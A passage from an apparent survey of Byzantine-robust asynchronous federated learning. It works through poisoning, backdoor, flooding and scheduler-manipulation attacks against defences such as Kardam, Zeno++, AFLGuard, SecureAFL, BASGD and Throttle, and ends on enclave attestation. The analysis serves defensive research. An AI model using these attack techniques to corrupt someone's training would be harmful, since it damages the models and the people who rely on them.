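| Centred clipping | 73.2% | 46.8% | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On uneven MNIST data, only the median beat the plain mean. FLTrust, which uses a small clean dataset held by the server, did much better, averaging 88.3% on uneven MNIST and 69.3% on uneven CIFAR-10. These averages include both weak and strong attacks, so they don't show how a rule performs against an attacker who picks the attack that works best against that rule.

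In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained on MNIST using worker momentum and 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and reported each rule's worst accuracy across six attacks. The median reached 86.8% when they sorted half the data by label before distributing it, but fell to 9.2%, about the level of guessing, when they sorted 70%. With 70% sorted, the trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and a rule they show to be equivalent to centred clipping also ended at 9% to 10%, while their own rule, which ignores distant updates instead of shortening them, reached 92%. They chose the attack settings and made one attack stronger than in earlier work, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

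Krum works especially poorly on uneven data because honest updates form several groups. It may switch groups between rounds, or select a false update placed between the groups. Tripathi and colleagues found that Krum averaged only 26% to 28% accuracy across their attacks on very uneven CIFAR-10 data.

A delayed honest worker is hard for the rule to handle for much the same reason as one with unusual data: both send genuine gradients that lie far from the rest. But a host can choose which workers are late and change its choice at any time, and these benchmarks don't test that.

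Methods for uneven data may therefore help only partly with delay. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. For the gradients 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10 with f = 1, the averages are 5.5 twice and 7.75 three times. The median falls from 10 to 7.75, which is closer to the honest average of 6.4 but still far from the correct gradient of 1.

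## Can a server judge each update as it arrives?

A server can judge updates one at a time if it can compare them with something, such as earlier gradients or a gradient from its own trusted data. Filters that do this stop many false updates, but they also reject honest ones. In simple calculations, most of them limit the harm from a single outdated gradient. But a host that controls timing can make some filters reject updates from workers it chooses, and only the filters with trusted data offer a way to detect that the host is selecting minibatches.

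### Kardam

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, presented Kardam as the first asynchronous form of SGD to cope with Byzantine workers. It relies on honest gradients changing gradually as the model moves. Each worker p compares its latest gradient with its previous one and divides the change by the distance between the two models it used:

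K_p = |g_p − g_p,prev| / |w_p − w_p,prev|.

With the loss x²/2, this ratio is 1 for any two points. When a gradient g arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio, but from the gradient it applied last and the length of its own last step:

K = |g − g_last| / |w(t) − w(t−1)|.

Kardam is set to withstand f Byzantine workers out of n, where f must be less than n/3. The server accepts g only if K is no larger than the (n − f)-th smallest of the workers' own ratios.

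A second filter limits how often the server accepts gradients from the same workers. It rejects a gradient if accepting it would mean that some group of f workers had supplied more than f of the last 2f + 1 accepted gradients. Because at most f workers are Byzantine, at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 successive accepted gradients must come from honest workers. Kardam's convergence proof depends on this guarantee.

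The rule in effect requires all 2f + 1 gradients to come from different workers. If one worker appeared twice, that worker and f − 1 others would have supplied at least f + 1 of them, which the rule forbids. With ten workers and f = 2, a worker has to wait for four others between its turns, however fast it is. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether this is too strict for asynchronous training, and note that it can reduce the schedule to a shuffled rotation. They also prove that some limit is necessary, because if delays are unbounded and one worker can supply any number of gradients in a row, a single Byzantine worker can keep training from converging.

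Finally, Kardam damps stale gradients by giving them less weight.

### Comparing updates with the server's own gradient

The impossibility proof does not consider a server with data of its own. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, give the server a small validation set and ask whether an update would lower the loss on it. Testing this directly for every update would be slow, so the server uses an approximation. It keeps a validation gradient v, rescales each arriving gradient g to the same length as v, and accepts it if

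η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ|g|² ≥ −ηε.

Here η is the learning rate, and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The constant ρ makes the test stricter and ε makes it more lenient. Because g and v have the same length, the test depends only on the angle θ between them and the length of v:

cos θ ≥ ρ/η − ε/|v|².

Xie and colleagues used η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. If |v| is 10, the cosine must be above about 0.02, so the gradient must point at least slightly the same way as v. If |v| is below about 0.31, every gradient passes, even one pointing the opposite way, but the rescaling keeps the gradient's effect small.

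Zeno++ works without identifying which worker sent a gradient, and it sets no limit on how stale a worker's gradient can be or how many workers are Byzantine. The convergence proof relies only on each accepted gradient having passed the test, so it does not require sample-arrival independence either. However, the theorem does not show that the gradient becomes small. For any gradient to pass, ρ/η can be at most 1 + ε/|v|². Combined with the minimum value of ρ that the theorem requires, this makes the permitted error, up to constants, at least as large as the assumed maximum of the squared gradient.

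AFLGuard, proposed by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, also compares each update g with one that the server computes from trusted data, g_s. It checks length as well as direction, and accepts g only if

|g − g_s| ≤ λ|g_s|.

With λ = 0.5, for example, an accepted update must point within 30 degrees of the server's update and be between 0.5 and 1.5 times as long. Fang and colleagues argue that Zeno++ can reject honest updates because delays, or differences between the trusted data and a client's data, can make the client's gradient point in a different direction from the server's. But AFLGuard also compares each client's update with the server's, so a small λ would make it reject many honest updates too.

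### How many honest updates the filters reject

In 2019, Xie and colleagues compared Zeno++ with Kardam on CIFAR-10, using ten workers and random delays. Four or eight of the workers were Byzantine and sent the correct gradient multiplied by −10. Kardam rejected all the false gradients, but also nearly 99% of the correct ones. It did worse than training on only the server's 2,500 validation images. Zeno++ rejected about 50% of the correct gradients and still made reasonable progress with eight Byzantine workers.

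Four Byzantine workers out of ten exceed Kardam's limit of a third, so these experiments do not test its guarantee. For ten workers and f = 2, Damaskinos and colleagues had calculated that 75% to 80% of delivered gradients would be honest and pass the smoothness test. Xie and colleagues partly attribute Kardam's poor result to long runs of Byzantine gradients, which violate the ordering of gradients that Kardam requires.

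Kardam's definitions suggest another possible cause. Honest gradients from different minibatches differ even when the model is the same. The server divides this random difference by the length of a single step, while a worker divides it by the distance the model moved between the worker's two readings of it, which is about ten steps when ten workers take turns. If the random difference dominates, the ratio the server computes for an honest gradient on arrival can be several times the limit.

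*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) found a similar weakness in a separate test with three Byzantine workers, where Kardam rejected about the same share of honest gradients as of Byzantine ones. But the rejection rate must depend on the set-up. In later tests by Gao and colleagues, Kardam reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30,000 rounds without an attack. A rejection rate of 99% would have left only 300 updates, and Kardam could hardly have reached that accuracy with so few.

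The 50% rate for Zeno++ may also come from random differences between minibatches. If these differences are much larger than what the gradients have in common, an honest gradient is about as likely to point slightly away from v as slightly towards it.

### SecureAFL

Gao and colleagues designed SecureAFL to work without trusted data. The server stores past models and updates, and tests the smoothness of each client's updates against that client's own history:

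K_i = |g_i − g_i,prev| / |w_i − w_i,prev|.

Here w_i is the model the client used for its new update g_i, and w_i,prev is the model it used for its previous update. The update passes if its ratio K_i is no higher than the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. If every client is honest and the ratios do not change much over time, about a fifth of updates should fail.

The server then estimates what each of the other n − 1 clients would send for the current model w(t):

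ĝ_k = g_k + H_k · (w(t) − w_k).

The server estimates an update for each client k, so it has a full set to compare without waiting for the other clients. Each estimate uses the client's last update g_k, the model w_k used to compute it, and H_k, an approximation of the Hessian based on recent changes in the models and updates. If the new update passes the server's check, the server includes it with the estimates when taking the median. If not, the server still takes a step, using the median of the estimates alone.

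The evaluation covered five datasets, ten attacks and seven other methods, including plain asynchronous SGD. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. In the adaptive attack, malicious clients tailor their updates to the defence to move the combined update as far as possible. In the scaling attack, they plant a backdoor and enlarge their updates, and the last column shows how often the backdoor's trigger worked. AsyncDefender weights updates by their cosine similarity to the global model. Gao and colleagues say an attacker can exploit this by sending harmful updates that are well aligned with the model.

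| Method | No attack | Random updates | Adaptive attack | Scaling attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 22% | 80% | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 87% | 56% | 42% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 32% | 63% | 54% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 37% | 44% | 26% |
| AsyncDefender | 26% | 49% | 66% | 58% | 37% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 35% | 29% | 3% |

SecureAFL kept the success rate of all five backdoor attacks at or below 10% on all four image-classification datasets. Under the adaptive attack, Zeno++ had a lower error than SecureAFL on CIFAR-10, and SecureAFL's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 43% to 56%. When Gao and colleagues increased the share of malicious clients to 40% on Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL still had the lowest error of the methods compared. Its convergence proof requires an honest majority.

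The smoothness test offers little protection by itself. Under the adaptive attack on Fashion-MNIST, the full method had an error of 18%. The error was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, when the server didn't use the estimates, and also when it used them but accepted every update. When an average replaced the median, the error was 35%.

The estimates were also rough, with an average error of 81% of the length of the true update in rounds 200 to 300 and still 59% in the final part of training. Storing the history may be a problem for large models. With 50 clients and three stored differences per client, a model with a billion parameters would require storing 150 billion numbers, or about 600 gigabytes at four bytes each.

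### Honest updates that a host holds back

Nobody appears to have tested these filters against a host that chooses the delays. Xie and colleagues drew delays at random, as did Gao and colleagues, who found that SecureAFL remained stable on Fashion-MNIST when they raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50.

The next table therefore applies each rule to the loss x²/2 with a learning rate of 0.5. In the first two cases, an honest worker computes the gradient 8 at x = 8, and the host releases it only when the model has reached 1 in one case and −1 in the other. The third case is the earlier burst of three gradients from x = 8. The calculation assumes that trusted gradients are exact and up to date, that AFLGuard uses λ = 0.5, and that SecureAFL has exact estimates for at least two other workers. For Kardam, it assumes that the model's last step before the late gradient was from 2 to 1 or from −2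 to −1.

| Method | Model after the late gradient, from x = 1 | Model after the late gradient, from x = −1 | Model after three gradients from x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Kardam, without damping | 1 (rejected) | −1 (rejected) | −4 |
| Zeno++ | 0.5 | −1 (rejected) | 1 |
| AFLGuard | 1 (rejected) | −1 (rejected) | 4 (last two rejected) |
| SecureAFL | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Kardam rejects the single late gradient because it differs too much from the last one applied. Its ratio is |8 − 2| / |1 − 2| = 6, while the other workers' ratios are 1. Damaskinos and colleagues expected the filter to reject workers delayed in a more curved region of the loss, and they count a stale view of the model among the causes of Byzantine behaviour. But the burst of three gradients passes the filter because each gradient is identical to the one before, which makes the ratio zero. Only the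 damping can then limit the overshoot. If Kardam divided each gradient by its staleness plus one, the model would end at about 0.67.

Zeno++ accepts a late gradient that still points the right way, but shortens it to the length of the trusted gradient, v. Once the model has passed the minimum, the late gradient points the wrong way and Zeno++ rejects it. Both steps depend on v being recent, and in the experiments by Xie and colleagues it could be up to ten updates old. If v still came from x = 8, Zeno++ would accept all three gradients in the burst at full length, and they would move the model to −4.

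AFLGuard rejects the late gradient even at x = 1, where it points in the right direction, because it is eight times too long. A host could therefore exclude a chosen worker by delaying its updates until they fail the test. Kardam has the same weakness, and the host could also stop it from accepting any updates. With ten workers and f = 2, pausing six is enough, because the remaining four cannot supply five successive gradients from different workers.

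In SecureAFL, lateness alone does not raise an update's score, because the server compares the update with the model the client used. If a client's previous gradient was 10 at x = 10 and its new gradient is 8 at x = 8, the ratio of the change in gradient to the change in x is 1 whenever the update arrives. If the new gradient arrives late, it enters the median unchanged, but the estimates for the current model outnumber it and so determine the median. Estimation errors in practice would make this protection less exact.

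Reading the model too soon may be a bigger problem for a SecureAFL client than reporting late. If the host pauses all the other clients, the model changes only a little between one client's readings. Dividing ordinary differences between minibatches by that small change can then produce a ratio high enough for the server to reject an honest update.

### Honest updates that a host selects

In the earlier example with data points at 0 and 8, a host moved x from 4 to 6.45 with fresh gradients that all pulled towards 8. If the trusted data contain both points equally and v is up to date, Zeno++ with the settings that Xie and colleagues used would stop this drift at about 4.34. Beyond that point, v is long enough for the server to reject gradients pointing in the opposite direction to it.

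The protection would probably be weaker in a large network. A gradient from an uneven minibatch may be almost perpendicular to v, and could then pass the test as often as an ordinary gradient. Rescaling its length would still limit the damage, even if a worker multiplied its gradient by an old learning rate.

SecureAFL has no independent reference that could reveal the selection. Suppose there are nine workers and the last accepted update from five of them came from the data point at 8. The estimates for these five workers still point towards 8, so the median also moves the model towards 8. The smoothness test would not reliably prevent this, because honest workers also switch between the two data points in normal training. SecureAFL's convergence proof does not cover such a host either, because it assumes that honest updates are fair samples.

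### Is it realistic to require trusted data?

Xie and colleagues say that the validation set could come from a trusted third party, or from trusted workers who add noise to their data before sharing it. They also address the objection that the server could simply train on this clean data. In their tests, training on the validation images alone did badly, while Zeno++ could use the workers' much larger datasets. Fang and colleagues argue that it is practical for a service provider to collect and check a small dataset. Google, for instance, could ask its employees for examples to train a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The trusted data must be clean but need not match the clients' data exactly.

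*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) calls the requirement for trusted data a strong assumption and a privacy problem. Gao and colleagues also consider it unrealistic in most cases. They found that the errors of Zeno++ and AFLGuard rose sharply on Fashion-MNIST when clients' data was very uneven. Methods without trusted data face a related problem. Shen, Peng and colleagues argue in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (2026) that differences in data and devices undermine both comparisons between models and tests of consistency over time.

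Gao and colleagues helped the filters that use trusted data by drawing the trusted examples from the clients' own data, which a real server would not normally have. But they hindered the filters by using only 100 examples, compared with 2,500 in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so at least half of them had no trusted example.

The privacy objection mostly doesn't apply when a customer rents machines to train on its own data, as in the thread-scheduling attack, because the customer already has the training set and can check a sample of it. But if the server also runs on the rented machines, the host controls its timing too. In Zeno++, a background process updates the trusted gradient v, and the host could pause that process while the server continues to accept gradients. The server could prevent this by applying only a set number of updates before it requires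 a new v. The host could then still stall training, but it could not make the server keep relying on an old v.

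## Can a server limit the influence of workers that report often or at chosen times?

A server can stop a worker that reports often from dominating training. It can confine each worker to one buffer, accept one update per worker for each version of the model, or give repeated updates less and less weight. These limits work best when honest workers also report regularly, so a host that slows honest workers can weaken most of the limits. One method assumes that attackers always send fewer than half of the updates.

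### How flooding turns a minority into a majority

Suppose that two of ten workers are Byzantine and report six times as often as the others. While the eight honest workers send one update each, these two send 12, so 12 of every 20 updates are false. In general, if a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine and reports r times as often as the rest, its share of the updates is

δr / (δr + 1 − δ).

This share exceeds one half when r is above (1 − δ)/δ. Two workers in ten need to be more than four times as fast as the others, and one in a hundred needs to be more than 99 times as fast. A flooder that skips the gradient computation can easily reach such speeds.

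False updates can shift the model without looking extreme. Suppose the honest workers' loss is x²/2, so their gradient is x and pulls the model towards 0. The flooders could send x − 10, the gradient they would compute if their data put the minimum at 10. When all ten workers report equally often, plain asynchronous training settles near the solution of 0.8x + 0.2(x − 10) = 0, which is x = 2. When the flooders report six times as often as the honest workers, the equation becomes 0.4x + 0.6(x − 10) = 0, and the model settles near x = 6.

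A host can produce the same ratio without extra updates by slowing the eight honest workers to a sixth of their normal speed. The host does not need Byzantine workers either. If the other two workers are honest but their data pull towards 10, slowing the eight still moves the model from 2 to 6, and every gradient is genuine. A limit on each worker's contribution could therefore also help against manipulated scheduling, provided the host cannot get around it.

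### A fixed buffer for each worker

In BASGD, the method from *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, the server keeps B buffers and assigns worker s to buffer s mod B. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the latest model. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the B averages with a robust rule such as the median, takes one step and empties the buffers.

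To withstand r Byzantine workers with the median, the paper suggests using 2r + 1 buffers. If two of ten workers are attackers, that means five buffers of two workers each. The attackers can corrupt at most two of the five averages, however often they report, but they can still outweigh the honest workers that share their buffers. If an attacker sends six gradients for each one from its honest partner, the partner supplies only a seventh of the gradients in their average.

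The tests used 30 workers with random delays. On CIFAR-10, BASGD took fewer but more reliable steps, and its accuracy without an attack fell somewhat as the number of buffers grew. The momentum version, BASGDm, took 2% to 10% longer than plain asynchronous SGD to complete 160 epochs, while Kardam took about 30% longer. With three or six Byzantine workers, BASGD outperformed Kardam when attackers added noise to their gradients or multiplied them by −10.

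Thanks to worker momentum, BASGDm did better than BASGD against attacks that use knowledge of the honest workers' updates. But as in synchronous training, a paused worker's momentum can bring old gradients back into the model. None of the four attacks in the paper was a flooding attack.

BASGD's fixed assignment of workers to buffers also limits what a host can do. In an earlier example, the host gave three attackers among ten workers a majority by letting their updates into the first five places. This does not work against BASGD, because arriving early does not give a worker another buffer. A burst of updates from one state also has much less effect, since with ten buffers, 100 such updates can produce at most ten steps instead of 100. The server holds the learning rate, so a paused worker cannot bring back an old one. These conclusions are inferred from the algorithm, not from tests.

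Delay remains a problem because BASGD's convergence theorems allow at most r workers in total to be Byzantine or delayed beyond a set limit. If r attackers are already present, the host can void the guarantee by delaying one honest worker past that limit. For example, suppose the model is at x = 1, with the loss x²/2 and a learning rate of 0.5. Two buffers contain the correct gradient, 1, and two contain a false value, 100. The host has paused both workers assigned to the fifth buffer and now releases one old gradient, 10, computed at x = 10. The median of 1, 1, 10, 100 and 100 is 10, so the model moves to −4.

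If a BASGD server has not taken a step within a set time, it empties all the buffers and redistributes the responsive workers among them, so a few workers that stop reporting cannot block training for long. But a host can pause all the workers in one buffer until the time runs out, which makes the server throw away every gradient in the other buffers too. The host could then repeat this with a different group. In the image experiments the time limit was one second, so each repetition would waste about a second of every worker's computation.

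### Why mixed staleness hides false updates

Pang and colleagues present the main criticism of buffering. Their attack, PoiSAFL, exploits the variation among honest updates in a buffer, which is greater than in a synchronous round because the clients started from different versions of the model. A server that rejected every unusual update would also reject honest updates from slow clients, so an attacker can submit malicious updates that stay within the range the server has to accept.

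To show this spread, the researchers trained a small network on clothing images with 60 clients, all with similar data. In a single round without an attack, the updates were far more scattered in buffered training than in synchronous training. In another test, the researchers made the slowest 20% of clients malicious. Flipping the labels of the training data or the signs of the updates did more damage in buffered training than in fully asynchronous training, where these clients take part less often.

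PoiSAFL targets three kinds of defence: those that compare updates with one another or with a reference, those that test each client's model on trusted data, and those that check whether the model makes confident predictions, as a properly trained model should. The attacker estimates how unusual the stalest honest model would look, then trains harmful models that look roughly no more unusual than that. Pang and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy under all three kinds, and by more than earlier attacks did. They conclude that adding existing defences to buffered training gives "a false sense of security".

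The attack also depends on how often the malicious clients take part. Pang and colleagues assume the attacker can prepare a false model faster than the fastest honest client can train, so its clients can contribute to every buffer. If 12 of 60 clients are malicious and each honest client reports every fourth round, an average buffer contains 12 malicious and 12 honest updates, although only a fifth of the clients are malicious.

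Many servers reduce the weight of stale updates, which makes this imbalance worse. In the researchers' count, the malicious updates always have a staleness of 1, the lowest possible value. If the honest updates have a staleness of 4 and the server divides each update's weight by its staleness, the honest updates have a total weight of 3 and the malicious ones have 12, which gives the attackers 80% of the weight.

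The attacker knows how often each client takes part and how stale the stalest update is, but not the honest clients' data or models, or which defence is running. Pang and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that the attacker controls at least one of the fastest clients.

BASGD already combines updates in buffers, although Pang and colleagues write that no earlier work had designed a defence specifically for buffered training. Its fixed buffers should remove the advantage of taking part in every round, because each client can affect only one buffer's average. The buffers do not remove the spread among updates caused by different model versions. A host could increase that spread by delaying a few honest workers, which would make false updates harder to detect. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

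### One update per version of the model

Catalyst, the method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, reduces the spread by first collecting only updates computed from the newest model. If at most f clients are Byzantine, the server waits for 2f + 1 such updates from different clients. It groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps the largest group. It then shortens any update in that group that is longer than the median, averages the group and uses the result to update the model.

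The server records which clients have reported for each version, and a client that finishes early waits for the next version. Sending 100 updates therefore gives a client no more influence on a version than sending one.

Slow clients can still contribute. When a client sends an update based on an older model, the server groups it with the 2f + 1 updates that arrived in time. If the late update fits, the server can include it in the next change to the model. The server also sends the late client the newest model. This is meant to avoid the waits of synchronous training. In the paper's test with 100 clients, increasing the spread in computing power twelvefold doubled the running time of synchronous training.

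The paper compares Catalyst with Kardam, BASGD and undefended asynchronous training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia text. Catalyst's accuracy was up to 1.54 times that of earlier asynchronous methods when attackers perturbed their updates, and up to 1.75 times when they inverted their gradients. These are the best cases, so they do not show how large the advantage usually was.

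Timing still affects which clients' updates the server uses. Suppose that ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server waits for 21 updates. If the malicious clients are always quick, they supply ten of the 21. Their share rises from 10% to 48%, but it cannot reach half. The paper assumes that malicious clients know exactly when every other client will report and can send their updates just before or after, but cannot delay the others.

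A host that can delay honest clients could also choose which 11 of the 90 honest clients in this example report in time. Clients that hold most of the examples of some class might then always be late, and the server could reject their genuine updates because they differ from those of clients that lack this class. However, the host could not fill the group of 21 with stale gradients, because every gradient in the group must come from the newest model. This protects better than BASGD does against a host that releases old gradients.

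The host could also stop training by allowing fewer than 2f + 1 clients to respond. The paper puts the minimum number of clients at 2f + 1, but if there are fewer than 3f + 1, the malicious clients can also stop training by staying silent.

### Counting updates instead of workers

Dahan and Levy argue that the fraction of Byzantine workers is the wrong measure for asynchronous training, because faster workers supply more of the updates. They instead require that Byzantine workers send less than half of the updates. Their robust rules weight each worker, so a fast worker, whose vector may draw on many more samples, can count for more than a slow one.

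A weighted median sorts the workers' values and adds up their weights until the sum passes half the total weight. Suppose eight honest workers, each with weight 1, send the value 1, and two flooders, each with weight 6, send 100. The honest workers have only 8 of the total weight of 20, so the weighted median is 100. The ordinary median of the ten workers' latest values would be 1. Weighting by the number of updates makes better use of fast honest workers, but it also gives flooders more influence.

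Dahan and Levy exclude this case by assumption. They require that, for every t, Byzantine workers send at most λt of the first t updates, where λ is a constant below one half. Taken literally, this means that the first two updates must both be honest. A host could break the condition at the start by holding back the honest workers, and the assumption gives the server no way to enforce it. Otsuka and colleagues object that such assumptions avoid the main difficulty of asynchronous training, which is that an attacker can flood the server with updates.

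The guarantee also weakens well before the limit. For the weighted median, the error bound is proportional to

(1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))².

This factor is about 1.8 when attackers send 20% of the updates, 9 at 40% and 30 at 45%. Dahan and Levy add a second step that multiplies the factor by λ, the attackers' share of updates, which reduces these values to about 0.36, 3.6 and 14. With this step, the factor is zero when attackers send no updates.

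Under its assumptions, the method has an error bound for convex losses that keeps shrinking as honest workers contribute more data and does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. Earlier asynchronous methods did not achieve this. To obtain this result, Dahan and Levy combine the weighted rules with a form of momentum that uses the whole history of gradients. But the proof assumes that delays are bounded and that arrivals are independent of the data samples, so it does not cover a host that chooses delays according to the data.

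### Less weight for each repeated update

Throttle, the 2026 method of Otsuka and colleagues, limits flooding without assuming that most updates are honest. Training proceeds in rounds, but the server applies every update on arrival. It multiplies a worker's first update in a round by 1/n, where n is the number of workers. It multiplies the second by 1/q, the third by 1/q², and so on, where q is greater than 1. When every worker has reported at least once, the round ends with the restart described earlier, and the server resets the weights.

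To find the most weight that one worker can have in a round, write S for the sum 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ + … . Multiplying it by q gives 1 + S, so qS = 1 + S and S = 1/(q − 1). A worker's total weight is therefore always below

1/n + 1/(q − 1).

With ten workers, the limit is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for q = 3, and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for q = 11. For comparison, the first updates of all ten workers together have a weight of 1, the same as one synchronous step. When q is smaller than n, a worker's second update counts more than its first. With q = 3, the first has a weight of 0.1 and the second has a weight of 0.33.

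This limits each worker's total weight, but not the share of the weight that attackers control. That share also depends on how often the honest workers report before the round ends. The table shows the result when two of ten workers flood the server without limit.

| q | Limit for one worker | Attackers' share if honest workers report once | Attackers' share if honest workers report five times |
|---|---|---|---|
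| 1.1 | 10.1 | 96% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 84% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 11 | 0.2 | 33% | 20% |

If the honest workers report many times, they approach the same limit as the flooders, and the attackers' share falls towards their share of the workers. If the honest workers report only once, a small q gives little protection. A host that cooperates with the flooders could arrange this by letting each honest worker through once per round. To keep b flooders below half of the weight in that case, q must exceed

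1 + bn/(n − 2b),

which is about 4.3 for two flooders among ten workers. A larger q has a cost, because it also wastes much of the work of fast honest workers. With q = 11, a worker that reports five times has only twice the weight of one that reports once.

Otsuka and colleagues prove that Throttle converges for non-convex losses up to a remaining error. Part of this error comes from noise in the gradients, as in synchronous robust training. The rest grows with the square of the number of Byzantine workers and shrinks as q increases. The proof sets no limit on the share of updates that Byzantine workers send, but it assumes that all honest workers draw from the same data and that their gradients are unbiased and have norm at most G.

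Under that last assumption, the squared length of the true gradient can never exceed G², so an error bound above G² adds no information. With five Byzantine workers among 20, and before counting the constants in the proof, the part of the bound due to flooding is at least 2.4G² for q = 1.5 and 12G² for q = 1.1. The researchers tested these two values of q, so the theorem does not explain the good results in their experiments.

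### How Throttle performed under flooding

The main experiment trained a small network on MNIST with five Byzantine workers. The total number of workers was 20 according to the paper's appendix, but 25 according to its main text. The fastest honest workers were 15 times as fast as the slowest. In the flooding attacks, the Byzantine workers sent between 33% and 94% of all updates, either repeating one random vector or drawing a new one each time. The researchers report that Throttle stayed accurate under flooding that severely degraded several of the other methods. It outperformed BASGDm when the Byzantine workers repeated a single vector.

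A plausible explanation for BASGDm's weakness in that test is that small errors added up over many steps. BASGDm used 11 buffers, and the five attackers could fill five of them with the same false vector. If the trimmed mean removed the five highest and five lowest values, it kept only the middle one. With all five false values on one side, the middle value was always the honest value closest to them, so the error could be in the attackers' direction at every step.

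Throttle also shortened repeated updates to a length of 1, while the flooders' vectors had a length of 10. So some of its robustness may come from this clipping and not from the falling weights. The honest workers' speeds also helped, because most of these workers could report several times before the slowest had finished, as in the last column of the table.

Throttle did much worse against an attack that reverses the average of the honest workers' recent updates and multiplies it by six. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 96% for BASGDm and 94% for a version of Dahan and Levy's method. One likely reason is that clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction. The attackers' average contains less noise than an honest gradient from 16 images, so more of its length points the wrong way. Otsuka and colleagues expect that momentum and a better clipping setting would narrow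 the gap.

Without attackers, Throttle learned faster than ordinary asynchronous SGD for the same number of gradients, including those it discards. On a simple least-squares problem with 40 workers, it ended 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ above the minimum loss with q = 1.5 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ above it with q = 1.1. Asynchronous SGD ended 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ above the minimum, and synchronous SGD 3.5 × 10⁻³. Otsuka and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the falling weights, which allow a somewhat larger learning rate. The comparison does not account for time.

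### When one worker never reports

If one worker never reports, a Throttle round never ends. The server keeps applying the other workers' updates, but with weights that shrink towards zero. With ten workers, the other nine can contribute a total weight of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 with q = 3, or 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 with q = 11. The model therefore moves about as far as it would in a few synchronous steps and then almost stops.

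Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker that slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. The delay had little effect on progress per gradient, although training became less stable with q = 1.5. However, the worker still supplied 1.7% of the updates (an equal share would be 2.5%), so the test provides little evidence about a worker that a host pauses indefinitely. A time limit like BASGD's would let training continue, but the host could then decide which workers miss the deadline.

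Even when all workers are honest, a host can exploit the time between a worker's first report and the end of the round. A burst of first updates moves the model no further than one synchronous step, because they all come from the same model and their weights sum to 1, but second updates can overshoot.

In one example, ten honest workers minimise the loss x²/2 from x = 8 with a learning rate of 0.5. The host holds back one worker and lets the other nine report once, which moves x to 4.4. Each of the nine then computes a second gradient at the model it received after its first report, where x is between 7.6 and 4.4. The host waits until all nine gradients are ready and releases them in turn. With q = 3, they move x to −4.6, where the loss is higher than before the burst, but with q = 11 they move it to about 1.9, closer to the minimum. Clipping at the setting the theorem assumes would not prevent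 the overshoot, because it leaves honest gradients unchanged.

The restart also gives the host some control over the training data. Throttle's workers read the model before they draw their examples, which limits how long a host can usefully hold back a chosen minibatch. But a host that can recognise the minibatches can let the gradients it prefers reach the server first, then release the worker it has held back. This ends the round and makes the server discard the gradients still in progress. The discards would look like a normal part of the method, but the surviving gradients would no longer be the fair samples that the proof requires.

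## Can trusted hardware, recomputation or training logs expose a manipulated order?

A signed log can expose a manipulated order if it records the model version, data and learning rate behind each update, and if someone has decided beforehand which orders are acceptable. Trusted hardware and recomputation mostly check whether the machines computed each update correctly, so an update can pass every such check and still do harm because of when the server applied it.

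In the earlier overshoot example, a verifier who repeats the three workers' calculations finds no error, yet their updates push the model past its minimum. To see what went wrong, the verifier must know that all three workers read the same version of the model and that the server applied their steps one after another.

### What attestation covers

When an enclave starts, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the code and data loaded into protected memory and signs it with a key that the host cannot read. The customer compares this hash with the expected one before sending any secrets. The signed hash covers only the program's initial state, so it does not show the order in which threads later ran.

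The host keeps control of scheduling because it has to share the processor among many programs and respond to disks and network cards. A program that could block interruptions could occupy a processor core forever. When the host interrupts an enclave thread, the processor stores the thread's working values in protected memory and restores them when the thread resumes. The thread then continues with the correct values and does not detect the interruption unless the program takes special measures.

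An attacker who doesn't control the operating system can still control this timing very precisely. In *Controlled Preemption*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary program that shared a processor core with its victim. Linux often lets a program that has just woken from sleep interrupt the one that is running. By repeatedly sleeping and waking, the attacking program interrupted its victim hundreds of times, letting it execute at most a few instructions in between. This also worked against SGX enclaves. But the attacker could use only about 8 milliseconds of processor time before Linux's fairness rules took effect, so this technique alone could not hold a thread back for hundreds of epochs, as a host easily can.

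SGX protects programs on ordinary processors, but most large models train on GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. In this mode, the training program runs in a protected virtual machine, which encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPU and can check the GPU's attestation. The cloud provider still decides when the virtual machine runs. The provider cannot control individual threads as directly as with SGX, because the virtual machine's own operating system schedules them. However, if each worker has its own virtual machine, the provider can pause a worker by pausing that machine.

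### Interruptions that an enclave can notice

Some SGX processors support AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave run its own routine whenever a thread resumes after an interruption. Intel introduced it to make it harder for attackers to advance a program one instruction at a time. Its value for asynchronous training is untested, but its design implies some limits.

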